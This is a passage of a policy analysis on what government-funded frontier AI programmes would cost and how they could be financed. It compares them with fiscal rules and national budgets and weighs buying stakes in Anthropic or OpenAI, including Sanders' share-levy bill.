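Much of the difference between the two compute budgets comes from their target dates. Juijn and colleagues wrote in 2024 and aimed at the frontier of 2026, whereas Leicht's project would finish building in about 2030. If the cost of a leading cluster grows 1.9-fold a year, as Abecassis and colleagues assume, it rises thirteenfold in four years, slightly more than the difference between the budgets. The estimates therefore agree better than they appear to. The price depends heavily on which year's frontier a government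 wants to reach, so a government that adopted an old plan unchanged would build a cluster that was already behind the frontier.

The plans also have different aims. Juijn and colleagues wanted to spread the money over several new lines of research rather than compete with American companies at their own methods. Leicht wants to copy the method that already works, at the scale of a leading developer. *Airbus for AI* postpones any attempt to reach the frontier.

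Pooling lowers the totals further. Tan and colleagues and Abecassis and colleagues count on computers that governments already own or have promised, so the cost of those machines appears in other budgets. Pooling can save real money where countries would otherwise duplicate each other's work, but scattered supercomputers cannot match one large cluster, because chips that train a model together must exchange data at high speed. Juijn and colleagues concluded that spreading the chips across all member countries would waste too much of their capacity, and wanted at most five sites.

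### Pay

Leicht's plan and the one by Juijn and colleagues would each employ about 3,000 people, but Leicht's staff would each cost roughly ten times as much. At his rates, staff alone would cost about $16 billion a year, more than Juijn and colleagues' entire budget.

The argument over public pay goes back at least to September 2024, when Sitaraman and Pascal published *The National Security Case for Public AI*. They wanted the US federal government to own and run its own data centres and models, and to regulate private AI companies somewhat like utilities. They expected "a more affordable mission-driven staff" to replace expensive contractors. They answered the objection that this would cost too much by arguing that public AI would complement private AI and address needs that companies neglect, such as safety research. They also cited the atomic bomb, the Moon landings and the internet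 as cases where the government had successfully built new technology.

Glenn Lockwood, who had worked in government supercomputing before moving to the AI infrastructure business, replied the next month in *A critique of the call for public AI*. He thought that affordable AI experts did not exist. To match the companies, the government would have to pay them more than the US president's salary of $400,000. Even the average pay of €500,000 in *CERN for AI* exceeds that, and the senior researchers in Leicht's plan would earn 12 to 20 times as much as the president.

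Lockwood's objection was only partly about money. Good researchers also want colleagues who perform well and decisions that do not wait for everyone's consent, and he doubted that government could offer either. He called training frontier models in parallel with industry "really expensive, even by government standards", and asked what would happen to the computers when Congress failed to pass a budget. At the lower budget, each day they sat completely idle would waste about $33 million. Lockwood preferred partnerships with companies, which suited the United States in 2024 better than they suit a middle power that fears losing access to those companies.

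European experience supports part of his case. The International Center for Future Generations blames rigid public salaries for some of the difficulty in hiring AI experts, citing the EU AI Office's search for a lead scientific adviser. EuroHPC, the EU body that buys supercomputers, managed to add only 21 staff, bringing its total to 36. EU auditors reported that EuroHPC had too few administrators to handle recruitment and that specialists were scarce.

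Governments can exempt a new body from their usual pay scales. EuroHPC's legal form, a joint undertaking, allows competitive salaries, but EuroHPC chose restrictive hiring conditions. Britain's AI Safety Institute bypassed much of the usual procedure and recruited well-known researchers quickly. So the limits are mostly political, because ministers would have to defend paying ordinary engineers several times a prime minister's salary while holding down the pay of nurses and teachers. Saving on salaries could still be a mistake in a programme the size of Leicht's, which would spend about $70 billion a year on compute. A weak team could easily waste more of that than the government saved on pay.

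### Whether a cheaper programme would do

A middle power that does not need to reach the frontier avoids most of these costs. Research compute for a programme that follows behind the frontier might cost less than $1 billion a year, judging by MiniMax and Z.ai.

In *European Public AI*, Tarkowski and Sieker (2026) want the EU to support a family of open models as shared public infrastructure. They think Europe lacks the resources to copy the United States or China and should not want to. They define sovereignty as the ability to keep critical services running under stress, which a model some months behind the frontier could provide. They also expect AI to change society gradually, so a short delay would matter less.

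A commenter on Silicon Continent, a blog on the European economy, makes a similar case for "staying several tiers behind". The commenter argues that most users have limited budgets and will settle for older, cheaper models, much as they keep old phones and cars. A country behind the frontier would then still have models that people wanted to use, and would keep its options open.

Another way to save money is to look for a new technical approach. Juijn and colleagues argued that private companies copy one another and neglect methods that might make AI more reliable, so a public institution could try several of these at once. In a follow-up, they cited the success of China's DeepSeek, which had far less money than its American rivals, as a sign that the richest developer would not always win. Their own plan was still expensive. Chips, connections and buildings took 78 per cent of the budget,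 because they expected any promising method to need a great deal of compute eventually.

Leicht considers new approaches long shots, because a company with more chips and researchers will probably find any better method first. He argues that followers risk losing sight of the frontier and also fall further behind as they work, because leading companies increasingly do research with their own stronger, unreleased models. A programme that aimed for the frontier and missed would become, in his words, "a subsidy-chasing fast-follower". He accepts that followers have uses, such as handling confidential data and giving customers an alternative to American suppliers, and would encourage them through ordinary economic policy.

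Abecassis and colleagues share most of these doubts. Licences can forbid military use of open models, and governments may stop companies from releasing the most capable ones. Businesses that use inferior models also become less efficient, a cost that does not appear in the follower's own accounts. But they disagree with Leicht about what happens if a large programme falls short, arguing that it would still bring researchers home, produce useful data and leave the members with more computers.

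If the programme in *CERN for AI* bought all its equipment and buildings at the start for €24.5 billion and closed after two years, about €15 billion of their value would remain, assuming the chips and connections lasted four years. Juijn and colleagues suggested renting the computers to companies and universities in that case. The amount recovered would depend on demand at the time, and the money spent on staff and electricity would be gone.

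The two sides disagree mainly about how much a lead of a few months is worth, and less about costs. If having the best models decides wars or the fate of whole industries, and the United States withholds them, a follower offers little protection and Leicht's conclusion is hard to avoid. For interruptions like June's, or for hospitals and ministries that can work with last year's model, he asks for far too much. Nobody has shown that the first situation is likely enough to justify spending more than a hundred times the price of a follower. *CERN for AI* includes a graph in which only a large investment earns a positive return, but its numbers are purely illustrative.

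At least one supporter of a large programme has changed position. In 2026 a commenter on Silicon Continent, who identified as a co-author of "CERN for AI", said they had "definitely moved away" from a publicly funded effort to compete directly at the frontier. The commenter was also sceptical of relying on open models. A US government evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in May suggested that such models were falling further behind, and the commenter suspected that Chinese developers had been reporting inflated results. The commenter still recommended that Europe build more compute, which would leave open who trains models on it and how close to the frontier they aim.

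## What national budgets and fiscal rules allow

Governments of rich countries spend between several hundred billion and several trillion dollars a year. Compared with that, $12 billion looks minor, and $125 billion looks large but not absurd. But nearly all of the money already goes to other things, most of these governments borrow to cover what taxes don't, and many must follow fiscal rules.

### The two budgets as shares of national income

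| | GDP | Government spending | Lower budget, % of GDP | Lower budget, % of spending | Upper budget, % of GDP | Upper budget, % of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $32 trillion | $7.4 trillion | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.39 | 1.7 |
| EU together | $22 trillion | $11 trillion | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.57 | 1.1 |
| Germany | $5.3 trillion | $2.7 trillion | 0.23 | 0.44 | 2.4 | 4.6 |
| Britain | $4.29 trillion | $1.96 trillion | 0.28 | 0.61 | 2.9 | 6.4 |
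| France | $3.5 trillion | $2.0 trillion | 0.34 | 0.60 | 3.6 | 6.3 |
| Canada | $2.4 trillion | $1.1 trillion | 0.50 | 1.1 | 5.2 | 11 |
| South Korea | $1.9 trillion | $0.7 trillion | 0.63 | 1.7 | 6.6 | 18 |

Spending covers all levels of government, except in the United States, where it is federal only.

Britain's row shows the method. The OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), the October forecast from the independent Office for Budget Responsibility, puts public spending in 2026–27 at £1,449 billion, or 45.6 per cent of GDP. GDP is therefore about £3,178 billion. At $1.35 to the pound, the lower budget is £8.9 billion and the upper budget £92.6 billion:

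- £8.9 billion ÷ £3,178 billion = 0.28 per cent of GDP
- £8.9 billion ÷ £1,449 billion = 0.61 per cent of spending
- £92.6 billion ÷ £3,178 billion = 2.9 per cent of GDP
- £92.6 billion ÷ £1,449 billion = 6.4 per cent of spending

*Το δημοσιονομικό έλλειμμα των ΗΠΑ εκτινάσσεται σχεδόν στα $2 τρισ* (reporter.gr, 2026) gives US federal spending of $7.4 trillion and a deficit of $1.993 trillion in the year to September. *CBO estimates October US deficit at $409 billion* (UA.News, 2026) puts that deficit at 6.2 per cent of GDP, which implies a GDP of about $32 trillion. The other rows use rounded estimates for 2026, converted at $1.15 to the euro. A 5 per cent error in any of them would not change the conclusions.

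The upper budget equals Britain's entire net public investment this year. Net public investment is all the state spends on new roads, hospitals, railways and equipment, minus depreciation of its existing assets.

No single treasury controls the $11 trillion in the EU row, which is mostly what 27 national governments spend on pensions, health care and salaries. The EU's own budget is only about €190 billion a year. The programme's lower budget would take 5 or 6 per cent of that, and its upper budget more than half.

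Sharing the cost would make the programme much easier to afford. Leicht's starting coalition of the EU, Canada and Australia has a combined GDP of roughly $26 trillion, so the upper budget would cost it just under 0.5 per cent of GDP. If members paid in proportion to their size, Germany would owe about $25 billion a year and Canada about $11 billion. South Korea and Canada could not realistically fund the project alone, and Leicht thinks no government could. Germany could in principle, since the project would cost 2.4 per cent of its GDP and it has taken on defence commitments of similar size.

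### Debt, interest and rival claims

Governments would be starting from a weak fiscal position. The International Monetary Fund forecast in October that public debt worldwide would pass 100 per cent of GDP before 2030, according to Xinhua's *IMF official highlights mounting global fiscal challenges* (2026). Business Today's *Global debt to hit 100% of GDP by 2029, warns IMF* reported in the spring that interest payments had risen from about 2 per cent to nearly 3 per cent of world GDP in four years. These payments will probably keep rising even where governments stop adding debt, because bonds issued at low interest rates years ago are maturing and governments have to replace them at today's higher rates.

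Those rates rose again in 2026 after war in the Middle East pushed up energy prices. The European Commission's *Autumn 2026 Economic Forecast shows continued growth amid higher inflation* (2026) put the yield on ten-year US government bonds at about 5.1 per cent, up from 4.4 per cent in April. The Commission attributed the rise partly to governments and private borrowers selling large amounts of long-term debt at the same time.

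In the United States, gross interest came to $115 billion in October alone, according to Cyprus Mail's *US starts 2027 fiscal year with record October budget deficit* (2026). That is nearly as much as the upper budget for a full year. Britain spent £109 billion on debt interest in 2025–26, and the OBR expects this to reach £160 billion in 2031–32, a rise of £51 billion, or almost six times the lower budget.

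The EU's combined deficit is on course to rise from 3.6 per cent of GDP in 2026 to 3.8 per cent in 2028. Over the same period its interest bill will reach 2.4 per cent of GDP, the highest for more than a decade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU growth defies expectations, but inflation, deficits loom over economic outlook* (2026). Germany is still the least indebted of the large European states, but the Commission expects its debt to rise from 62.8 per cent of GDP in 2025 to 68.9 per cent in 2028, according to inSüdthüringen's *Konjunktur* (2026).

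Supporters of a public programme could argue that the lower budget is small compared with ordinary changes in British borrowing, which moves by £16 billion when interest rates change by one percentage point. The same argument could be made for other spending. Rodrigo Valdes, who runs the IMF's fiscal department, told Xinhua that defence, ageing populations and climate investment are among the pressures on budgets. In Britain, the OBR calculates that departments without special protection need £11 billion more in 2031–32 to avoid real-terms cuts to day-to-day spending. That is roughly the size of the lower budget, so the programme would compete with courts, prisons and local services for money.

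Lenders are another, less predictable constraint. The IMF's *Fiscal Monitor* (2026) warned in April that investors had begun to question whether even large advanced economies could borrow without limit, after sudden rises in borrowing costs in Japan, the United States and parts of Europe. None of these rises was as severe as Britain's in 2022, when the government announced about £45 billion of unfunded tax cuts, bond prices fell sharply and the prime minister soon resigned. The upper budget is twice that sum every year. The comparison is not exact, since that government had also promised expensive energy subsidies and published no official forecast. Lenders might also prefer investment to tax cuts, although a speculative AI project would reassure them less than many other investments.

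### Which rules would stop which budget

Fiscal rules restrict borrowing much more than spending. If a government raised taxes to cover the full cost of the programme, none of the main rules in Europe or North America would prevent it. If it borrowed instead, the lower budget would conflict with the rules in Germany and France but fit narrowly within Britain's. The upper budget would break the rules in all three countries.

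Britain's main fiscal rule requires the current budget to be in surplus in 2029–30, which means taxes and other income must cover day-to-day spending and the government may borrow only to invest. The OBR expects a surplus of £15 billion. A second rule requires the public sector's debts, minus financial assets such as loans and shares, to fall as a share of GDP in the same year. The margin on this rule is £24 billion.

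If a British programme rented all its compute, the lower budget would count as day-to-day spending and cut the first margin from £15 billion to about £6 billion. The government would still comply, but not comfortably. The £15 billion assumes that fuel duty will rise as planned, but British governments have repeatedly put off the increase. If the duty stayed frozen, the first margin would be about £10 billion, and the programme would leave little more than £1 billion of it. OBR forecasts made three years ahead have typically missed by £34 billion. The upper budget is about six times the first margin of £15 billion and four times the second margin.

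Germany's constitutional debt brake limits the federal government's structural deficit (the deficit adjusted for booms and recessions) to 0.35 per cent of GDP, or about €16 billion a year. The lower AI budget of €10.4 billion would use roughly two-thirds of that allowance, which the government already needs for its existing budget.

In March 2025 the German parliament loosened the brake in three ways:

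- Spending above 1 per cent of GDP on defence, intelligence, civil protection and the security of computer systems no longer counts.
- The federal states, which previously had to balance their budgets, may together borrow 0.35 per cent of GDP.
- A new fund may borrow €500 billion over twelve years for infrastructure and climate protection.

A frontier model for the armed forces or for cyber defence could perhaps use the first exemption. One meant mainly for hospitals, universities and companies would be much harder to fit under it. The debt brake therefore prevents the government from borrowing for the lower budget unless ministers can fit it into an exemption. To borrow for the upper budget, they would have to classify €109 billion a year as defence spending or change the constitution again.

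EU members must also follow the Union's fiscal rules, which since 2024 have centred on net expenditure. Each government agrees on a path for how fast this spending may grow over four to seven years. Net expenditure excludes interest, EU-funded projects, one-off items and the extra unemployment benefits paid in a recession. It also subtracts revenue from new tax measures, so a French government that raised €10 billion in new taxes for an AI programme would stay on its path. If it borrowed the money, it would overshoot by 0.34 per cent of GDP in the first year. For a country with debt above 60 per cent of GDP, an overshoot of more than 0.3 per cent of GDP in one year, or 0.6 per cent in total, can lead to disciplinary proceedings.

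France has been in EU excessive-deficit proceedings since 2024, yet the Commission judged its draft budget for 2027 compliant and found Germany "at risk of non-compliance", according to The Brussels Times' *EU forecasts sharp fiscal challenges by 2027, urges action on skills shortages* (2026). Germany can get the worse verdict despite having far less debt because the Commission compares each country with its own agreed path. A good verdict is therefore little indication of how much more a country could safely borrow. The EU has also never fined a member for an excessive deficit, so lenders probably restrain borrowing more effectively than the penalties do.

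An escape clause in the EU rules lets governments exceed their spending path by up to 1.5 per cent of GDP a year from 2025 to 2028, as long as the extra money goes on defence. Germany is using the clause, but EU ministers did not activate it for France in 2025. If the whole programme counted as defence, the lower budget would fit under the clause, but Germany's upper budget would not. The clause would cover a programme launched in 2027 for only two years, ending at about the time Leicht expects a first frontier model.

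The United States has no comparable limit on its deficit. However, Congress must appropriate money for most programmes each year, and agencies may not spend without an appropriation. The next deadline is 11 December (Rainey, 2026, *Budget Deficit Tops $400 Billion in First Month of New Fiscal Year*). Congress can approve money for several years at once, but a later Congress can take back what an agency has not yet committed. Total federal debt also has a legal ceiling, which Congress raised to $41.1 trillion in 2025, and the debt has now reached $40 trillion. Congress has always eventually raised or suspended the ceiling. No US rule would therefore prevent even the upper budget, but a dispute over an unrelated issue could interrupt its funding.

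Canada and South Korea have looser arrangements. The Canadian government aims to cover day-to-day spending from revenue by 2028–29, while still borrowing for investment. Two South Korean governments proposed capping the deficit by law at 3 per cent of GDP, but parliament passed neither proposal. Funding the lower budget would be a political choice in both countries. The upper budget would be about twice Canada's recent federal deficit and more than double the cap South Korea considered.

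### Ways of raising the money

Raising taxes is the cleanest method because it leaves both the deficit and the debt unchanged. In Britain, adding a penny to the basic rate of income tax would raise most of the lower budget. But taxes are already on course to reach 37.9 per cent of GDP in 2027–28, above the previous record of 37.2 per cent, and will keep rising after that on current plans. Some politicians would rather tax the AI companies, for instance through a levy paid in shares.

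Ordinary borrowing counts towards the deficit when the government spends the money, and towards the debt until the government repays it. If Britain borrowed the whole lower budget each year for ten years at 5 per cent, near the middle of the 2026 range for its ten-year bond yields, it would have £89 billion of extra debt by the end, when the first chips would already have been scrapped. Interest on that debt would be about £4.5 billion a year, half the programme's annual cost.

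A special fund is a separate pot of money with its own permission to borrow. Germany's infrastructure fund is exempt from the national debt brake, but it still counts towards the government's deficit and debt in EU statistics. This is one reason German debt is rising so fast on the Commission's figures. Ministers also cannot create such a fund whenever they like. In 2023 Germany's constitutional court struck down an attempt to move €60 billion of unused pandemic credit into a climate fund, and the governing coalition broke up a year later in a dispute over the budget. An AI fund would need a solid legal basis from the start, which in Germany means a two-thirds majority in both chambers of parliament.

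Borrowing by the EU itself suits a joint programme best. If the EU borrows to make grants, the debt does not appear in any member's national accounts, but if it lends the money to members, their debts rise as if they had borrowed directly. An AI developer that the EU owned and financed could therefore stay out of national deficits at first, though members would still have to repay the debt through their contributions to the EU budget or through new EU taxes. The Commission's proposed budget for 2028 to 2034 sets aside €168 billion for the pandemic debt, or €24 billion a year, which is more than twice the lower budget.

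In European accounts, a loan guarantee costs the government nothing when it is signed. A private lender pays for the data centre, and the state promises to cover the loss if the borrower defaults. The loan counts as government debt only if the borrower fails or if statisticians conclude that the state was always going to pay. They would probably conclude this for a developer with hardly any customers. By contrast, Broadcom could guarantee the debts behind Anthropic's chips because Anthropic has revenue to pay the rent. American budget law is stricter and requires the government to budget for the expected loss at the outset. If officials expected to lose 30 cents in the dollar on a $12 billion loan, Congress would have to appropriate $3.6 billion before the government could guarantee it.

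Governments can also buy shares in the developer. This swaps one asset for another, so in principle it adds nothing to the deficit. Germany used this treatment when it put money into its state railway as equity instead of grants. But EU statisticians ask whether a private investor would have put in money on the same terms. If not, the purchase counts as a gift and goes into the deficit in full. They also ask whether the company's sales cover at least half of its costs. If not, the company counts as part of the government, and so do its spending and debts. A company like Anthropic, whose revenue nearly covers its costs, would easily pass the sales test, but a public programme that served a few ministries and universities would fail it.

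Britain's debt rule creates a similar problem, because it gives credit for financial assets, which do not include chips. OBR forecasts show public investment bodies such as the National Wealth Fund benefiting from this credit when they buy shares and make loans. If Britain owned the developer outright, all the developer's borrowing for its cluster would count against the rule. If Britain instead held a fifth of a multinational company, the shares would offset the money borrowed to buy them, for as long as they kept their value. The rule therefore favours a stake without national control, even though control is much of what a government worried about access would be paying for.

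### Why chips make awkward public investments

Many fiscal rules are looser for investment than for other spending. The reasoning is that future taxpayers will use a bridge or a hospital, so they can fairly help pay for it. This reasoning fits chips badly because they last only about five years. If the EU bought chips in 2027 with debt on the same terms as its pandemic bonds, the last of which it repays in 2058, taxpayers could still be paying for the chips about 25 years after the last one was scrapped.

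Britain's main rule catches part of this, because depreciation counts in the current budget:

current deficit = day-to-day spending + depreciation − receipts

Suppose the government buys £8.9 billion of chips every year from 2027–28 and writes off each batch over five years. For comparison, suppose it spends the same amount on bridges and writes them off over 50 years.

| Charge to the current budget | 2027–28 | 2028–29 | 2029–30 | 2031–32 |
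|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | £1.8 billion | £3.6 billion | £5.3 billion | £8.9 billion |
| Bridges | £0.2 billion | £0.4 billion | £0.5 billion | £0.9 billion |

After five years, spending on chips counts against the fiscal rule as much as the same spending on salaries would. But the test year is 2029–30, when the charge for the chips would still be only £5.3 billion, while renting the same capacity would cost the full £8.9 billion. A chancellor with little room under the rule would therefore have a reason to buy chips even if renting were better value. This advantage is temporary, because the test year will later move forward one year at a time.

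Not all fiscal rules count depreciation as a cost. Germany's debt brake counts borrowing in the year it happens, and the country's infrastructure fund can finance purchases that wear out long before the debt is repaid. Statisticians also count research and software as investment, so part of the researchers' pay might qualify for favourable treatment too. A frontier model is a more unusual asset than a chip because competitors may overtake it within months. To account for such a programme honestly, a finance ministry would do better to treat nearly all of the spending as running costs, whatever the rules permit.

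### Limits that moved under pressure

Fiscal limits are political decisions, and European governments have relaxed them three times since 2020, each time by more than the lower budget. In July 2020 EU leaders agreed to borrow €750 billion jointly to recover from the pandemic, something many of them had ruled out for years. In March 2025 Germany approved its €500 billion fund. Two months later EU governments created a €150 billion scheme of joint loans for weapons.

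Leicht compares his $500 billion price with Germany's packages and calls it "substantial but not insurmountable". The German fund is larger in total, at about $575 billion, but it is spread over twelve years. It averages $48 billion a year, which is four times the lower budget and less than 40 per cent of the upper one.

However, these decisions followed obvious emergencies. The pandemic had closed shops and schools across the continent. Germany acted after three years of war in Ukraine, and within weeks of a public quarrel between the American and Ukrainian presidents that made US protection look doubtful. The June order on Anthropic's models was minor by comparison.

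Such borrowing also needed wide agreement, which was expensive to get. All 27 national parliaments or governments had to approve the pandemic borrowing, which took until May 2021. Germany's incoming government needed two-thirds of the Bundestag and could not count on that in the newly elected parliament, so it recalled the old one. To win over the Greens and the federal states, it promised €100 billion to the climate fund and another €100 billion to the states. Two-fifths of the money went on winning agreement, or at least helped to secure it, which makes Leicht's $80 billion for political support seem less strange. Joint projects can also lose potential members. Canada agreed terms to join the weapons scheme in late 2025, but talks with Britain broke down over the entry fee.

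Borrowing was also cheaper then. The EU sold its first ten-year pandemic bond in 2021 at an interest rate of about 0.1 per cent. The earlier exceptions have left less room for new ones, because the debt they created is part of what now worries the Commission and the IMF.

Still, governments keep finding money when a problem hurts voters directly. In 2026 they spent an average of about 0.5 per cent of GDP on subsidies and tax cuts to hold down oil prices, according to Xinhua. That is about what the upper budget would cost Leicht's coalition each year. A long American cut-off that stopped hospitals or factories from working might well create the same urgency for AI. But fuel subsidies help within weeks, whereas a frontier programme needs at least two years to produce a model. A government that waited for an emergency to win voters' consent would therefore get its model long after it was needed.

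### What the arithmetic leaves out

A programme's cost as a share of GDP shows how large a sacrifice it requires, but not whether a parliament will make it. During the 2026 midterm campaign, Donald Trump promised every adult American citizen a cheque for $5,000 if Republicans kept control of Congress. reporter.gr put the cost at more than $1 trillion, or eight years of the upper budget, when the deficit was already close to $2 trillion. A British government might struggle to find a hundredth of the cheques' cost for courts and prisons. The share of GDP also doesn't show whether anyone will sell the chips, or what the same money would achieve elsewhere.

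It also leaves out the cost of going without. The OBR assumes that AI will add 0.2 percentage points a year to Britain's productivity growth by the medium term. It separately estimates that productivity growth 0.5 points below forecast would add about £40 billion a year to government borrowing by 2030–31. At the same ratio, losing the whole gain from AI would cost the Treasury around £16 billion a year, nearly twice the lower budget.

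Nobody knows how much of that gain depends on models that the US government could withhold. If most of it does, and a domestic frontier model could replace them, £8.9 billion a year is a reasonable price for Britain. But Britain could have a model that trails the frontier for less than a tenth of that amount, which would be the better choice if such a model preserved nearly all of the gain.

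## Buying shares in existing companies instead

A government that wants a frontier developer could try to buy one. It would immediately get trained staff, working models and paying customers, whereas a new programme would need two years or more to reach the same point. The price of one such company, Anthropic, has been public since it listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026.

### What half a company costs

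Anthropic sold shares in its IPO at $83 each. At that price the company was worth $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion including employees' stock options and restricted shares, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). By the close on 4 December the price had reached $126, which made the existing shares worth $1.66 trillion, according to *Anthropic Aktie auf Rekordhoch* (2026). Options and restricted shares would bring the total to around $2.3 trillion.

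OpenAI is still private, so its value depends on what investors agree to pay in occasional funding rounds. The November round valued it at $1.25 trillion, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). That was up from $852 billion in March but below the about $1.4 trillion OpenAI had hoped for.

| | Value | Cost of half | Share that $500 billion would buy |
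|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, existing shares | $1.66 trillion | $830 billion | 30% |
| Anthropic, with options and restricted shares | $2.3 trillion | $1.1 trillion | 22% |
| OpenAI | $1.25 trillion | $625 billion | 40% |

The $500 billion is four years of the upper budget. Four years of the lower budget, or $48 billion, would buy about 3 per cent of Anthropic or 4 per cent of OpenAI. A purchase would cost more than the table shows, because buying on this scale would drive up the price and owners usually want a premium to sell a company. A premium of 30 per cent would raise the cost of half of Anthropic's existing shares to nearly $1.1 trillion.

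The price can also change much faster than a parliament can approve a purchase. On 25 November Anthropic's shares fell as low as $73.85, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. At that price, half of them would have cost about $490 billion, slightly less than the upper budget over four years. Nine days later, the same half would have cost $340 billion more.

Buying is not necessarily worse value than building. Chips wear out, while a government could hold shares for decades or sell them. If it borrowed $830 billion at 5 per cent, the interest would be about $42 billion a year, a third of the upper budget. The bigger risk is a fall in the share price. A return to the November low would cut the value of the shares by $340 billion, nearly three years of the upper budget.

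### Profits and control

A share normally gives its owner a claim on the company's profits and a vote on its decisions. Anthropic has separated the two by issuing several classes of share, which Libnanews' *Anthropic closes its first session at $97.17* describes:

- Class A shares, which trade on the Nasdaq, have one vote each.
- Class N shares, which belong mainly to industrial partners, earn the same money but generally have no vote.
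- Class F is a single share with no claim on profits. It gives the co-founders' company 50.1 per cent of the votes on most questions.
- Class T shares elect certain directors.

A government could therefore buy every Class A share and still lose a shareholder vote to the founders. It would need the founders' agreement, or a law that overrode the share structure, to control the company.

Governments can also have some control over a company without a claim on its profits. In 2025 the United States took a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which lets it veto some corporate decisions, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. The US government did not need even a golden share for its June order, so shares would mostly give it some of the profits. It would need much more control to decide what a company builds, for example to put a model for public hospitals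 ahead of a better coding tool.

### Half the stock as a tax

Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to take shares without paying for them. His bill, the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would create a tax that companies pay in newly issued shares until the Treasury holds half of every class. The number of new shares depends on the stake:

new shares = existing shares × stake ÷ (1 − stake)

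To sell a government a 50 per cent stake by issuing new shares, a company has to double its number of shares. Anthropic has about 13.2 billion, so it would issue another 13.2 billion, and each existing owner's percentage of the company would halve.

The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI services, data centres, computing equipment or advanced robotics. A company with other businesses, such as Google, would have to split off its AI business within 90 days.

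In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Sen. Bernie Sanders' office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay every American more than $1,000 a year by distributing 5 per cent of its value. But under the bill, these payments must not require the fund to sell its shares, so the cash would presumably have to come from dividends. Companies that are still making losses and buying more compute are unlikely to pay large dividends.

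Sanders calls this a one-time tax, but the bill adds a charge whenever a company issues more shares, so that the government keeps its half. Suppose a company raises $10 billion from new investors after paying the levy. The investors expect shares worth $10 billion, and the government's half of the enlarged company is worth $5 billion more than before, so the existing private owners lose $5 billion. This would make raising money expensive in an industry that depends on it, which supports the objection in Reason's *Bernie Sanders proposes AI tax to give everyone 1000 a month* (2026) that the bill would probably reduce the value it is meant to capture.

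A seven-member commission would vote the government's shares and choose as many directors as those shares allow. These directors would have to promote aims such as worker welfare and public safety, even at the expense of profits. Because the levy covers every class of share, it would presumably force Anthropic to issue a second Class F share, and the founders would lose their majority. With exactly half the votes, the commission could block proposals but not pass any alone. If a company paid less than it owed, the bill would raise the government's target to 60 per cent, which would give the government outright control.

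The levy is cheap only if American courts accept it as a tax. The US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation, which normally means the market price. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) notes that companies or their shareholders may challenge the bill as unconstitutional. If judges treated the levy as a taking, the government could owe about $830 billion for half of Anthropic and about $7 trillion, nearly a year of federal spending, for the whole fund.

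LPE Project's *What a tax on AI can teach the left* defends the levy as a tax, citing a 1929 case in which the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells. This precedent is weaker than it sounds, partly because Maryland took only a tenth of the shells. In 2015, in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture*, the court ruled that the government had to compensate raisin growers for the part of their crop it required them to hand over. It distinguished the oyster case partly because wild oysters had belonged to the state, which has never been true of AI companies. Judges might be more lenient about new shares, though, because issuing them dilutes the owners' property without taking any shares from them.

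BillTrack50 (2026) lists one sponsor for the bill and no action since the Senate referred it to the Finance Committee on 18 June. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. Democrats won Congress in the November elections, but the bill lapses when the current Congress ends in January. A new version would need Donald Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto.

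### OpenAI's offer and the Intel deal

OpenAI has discussed giving the government 5 per cent of the company, which would be worth about $62.5 billion at its latest valuation. According to the Hindustan Times, the shares would probably go into a public fund, possibly modelled on Alaska's Permanent Fund, which invests oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. OpenAI also suggested that other American AI companies do the same. If the fund paid out 5 per cent of its value each year, OpenAI's contribution would give each American about $9 a year. Even with full voting rights, a 5 per cent stake would leave the decisions to the other owners.

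OpenAI may have wanted better treatment in return for its offer, which became public weeks after the government had asked the company to delay a model. Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In* (2026) raised the possibility that the aim was to reassure investors before a share sale. No deal has followed. Around the start of October, Trump told TIME that he "might" take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. As of July, Anthropic had held no talks about a government stake.

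In August 2025, the US government agreed to exchange $8.9 billion in grants it had awarded but not yet paid for 433.3 million Intel shares at $20.47 each. Intel issued only about 275 million of these at first, in return for $5.7 billion (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *How Trump Used Chip Funding to Secure a U.S. Stake in Intel*). It set the rest aside and releases them as the government pays for a separate chip programme. By late September 2026, it had released about 24 million more.

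The US government's Intel deal has been profitable so far. At the closing price on 30 October, all 433.3 million shares were worth about $28.5 billion, even after losing $12 billion in one day, according to The Vanguard USA's *Intel stock falls nearly 29%, US stake loses $12 billion* (2026). The government had received about 299 million of those shares, worth just under $20 billion.

The Intel stake gave the government very little control. Intel described the stake as passive, and said the government would have no board seat and would vote with the board, with limited exceptions. The government also dropped the construction and production milestones that Intel had to meet to receive the $5.7 billion. It probably had more influence over what Intel built when the funding was a conditional grant than it has as a shareholder. An Intel shareholder has sued over the terms, and a judge will hear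 the case on 10 December, according to *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026).

The same method would be hard to use on a frontier developer. Intel was short of cash and needed money that the government was holding. Anthropic has just raised about $79 billion by selling new shares, and OpenAI raised $122 billion in March. The government would have to pay the market price for their shares or find another way to put pressure on them.

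### Why middle powers cannot do the same

None of these methods would give a middle power control of a frontier developer. Germany can tax Anthropic's German sales, but it cannot order an American company to issue shares to the German state. It also has no large unpaid grants to exchange for shares. OpenAI made its offer to the US government, which can delay the release of its models and restrict their export.

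Foreigners can buy small stakes. MGX, an investment company from Abu Dhabi, invested in OpenAI's latest funding round, according to *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). Canada started a federal wealth fund in April with about US$18 billion, enough to buy 1 per cent of Anthropic. But the US government can block foreign purchases it considers a security risk, and it would almost certainly block a foreign state from taking over Anthropic. Even if it allowed a takeover, the company would have to obey American orders like the one in June.

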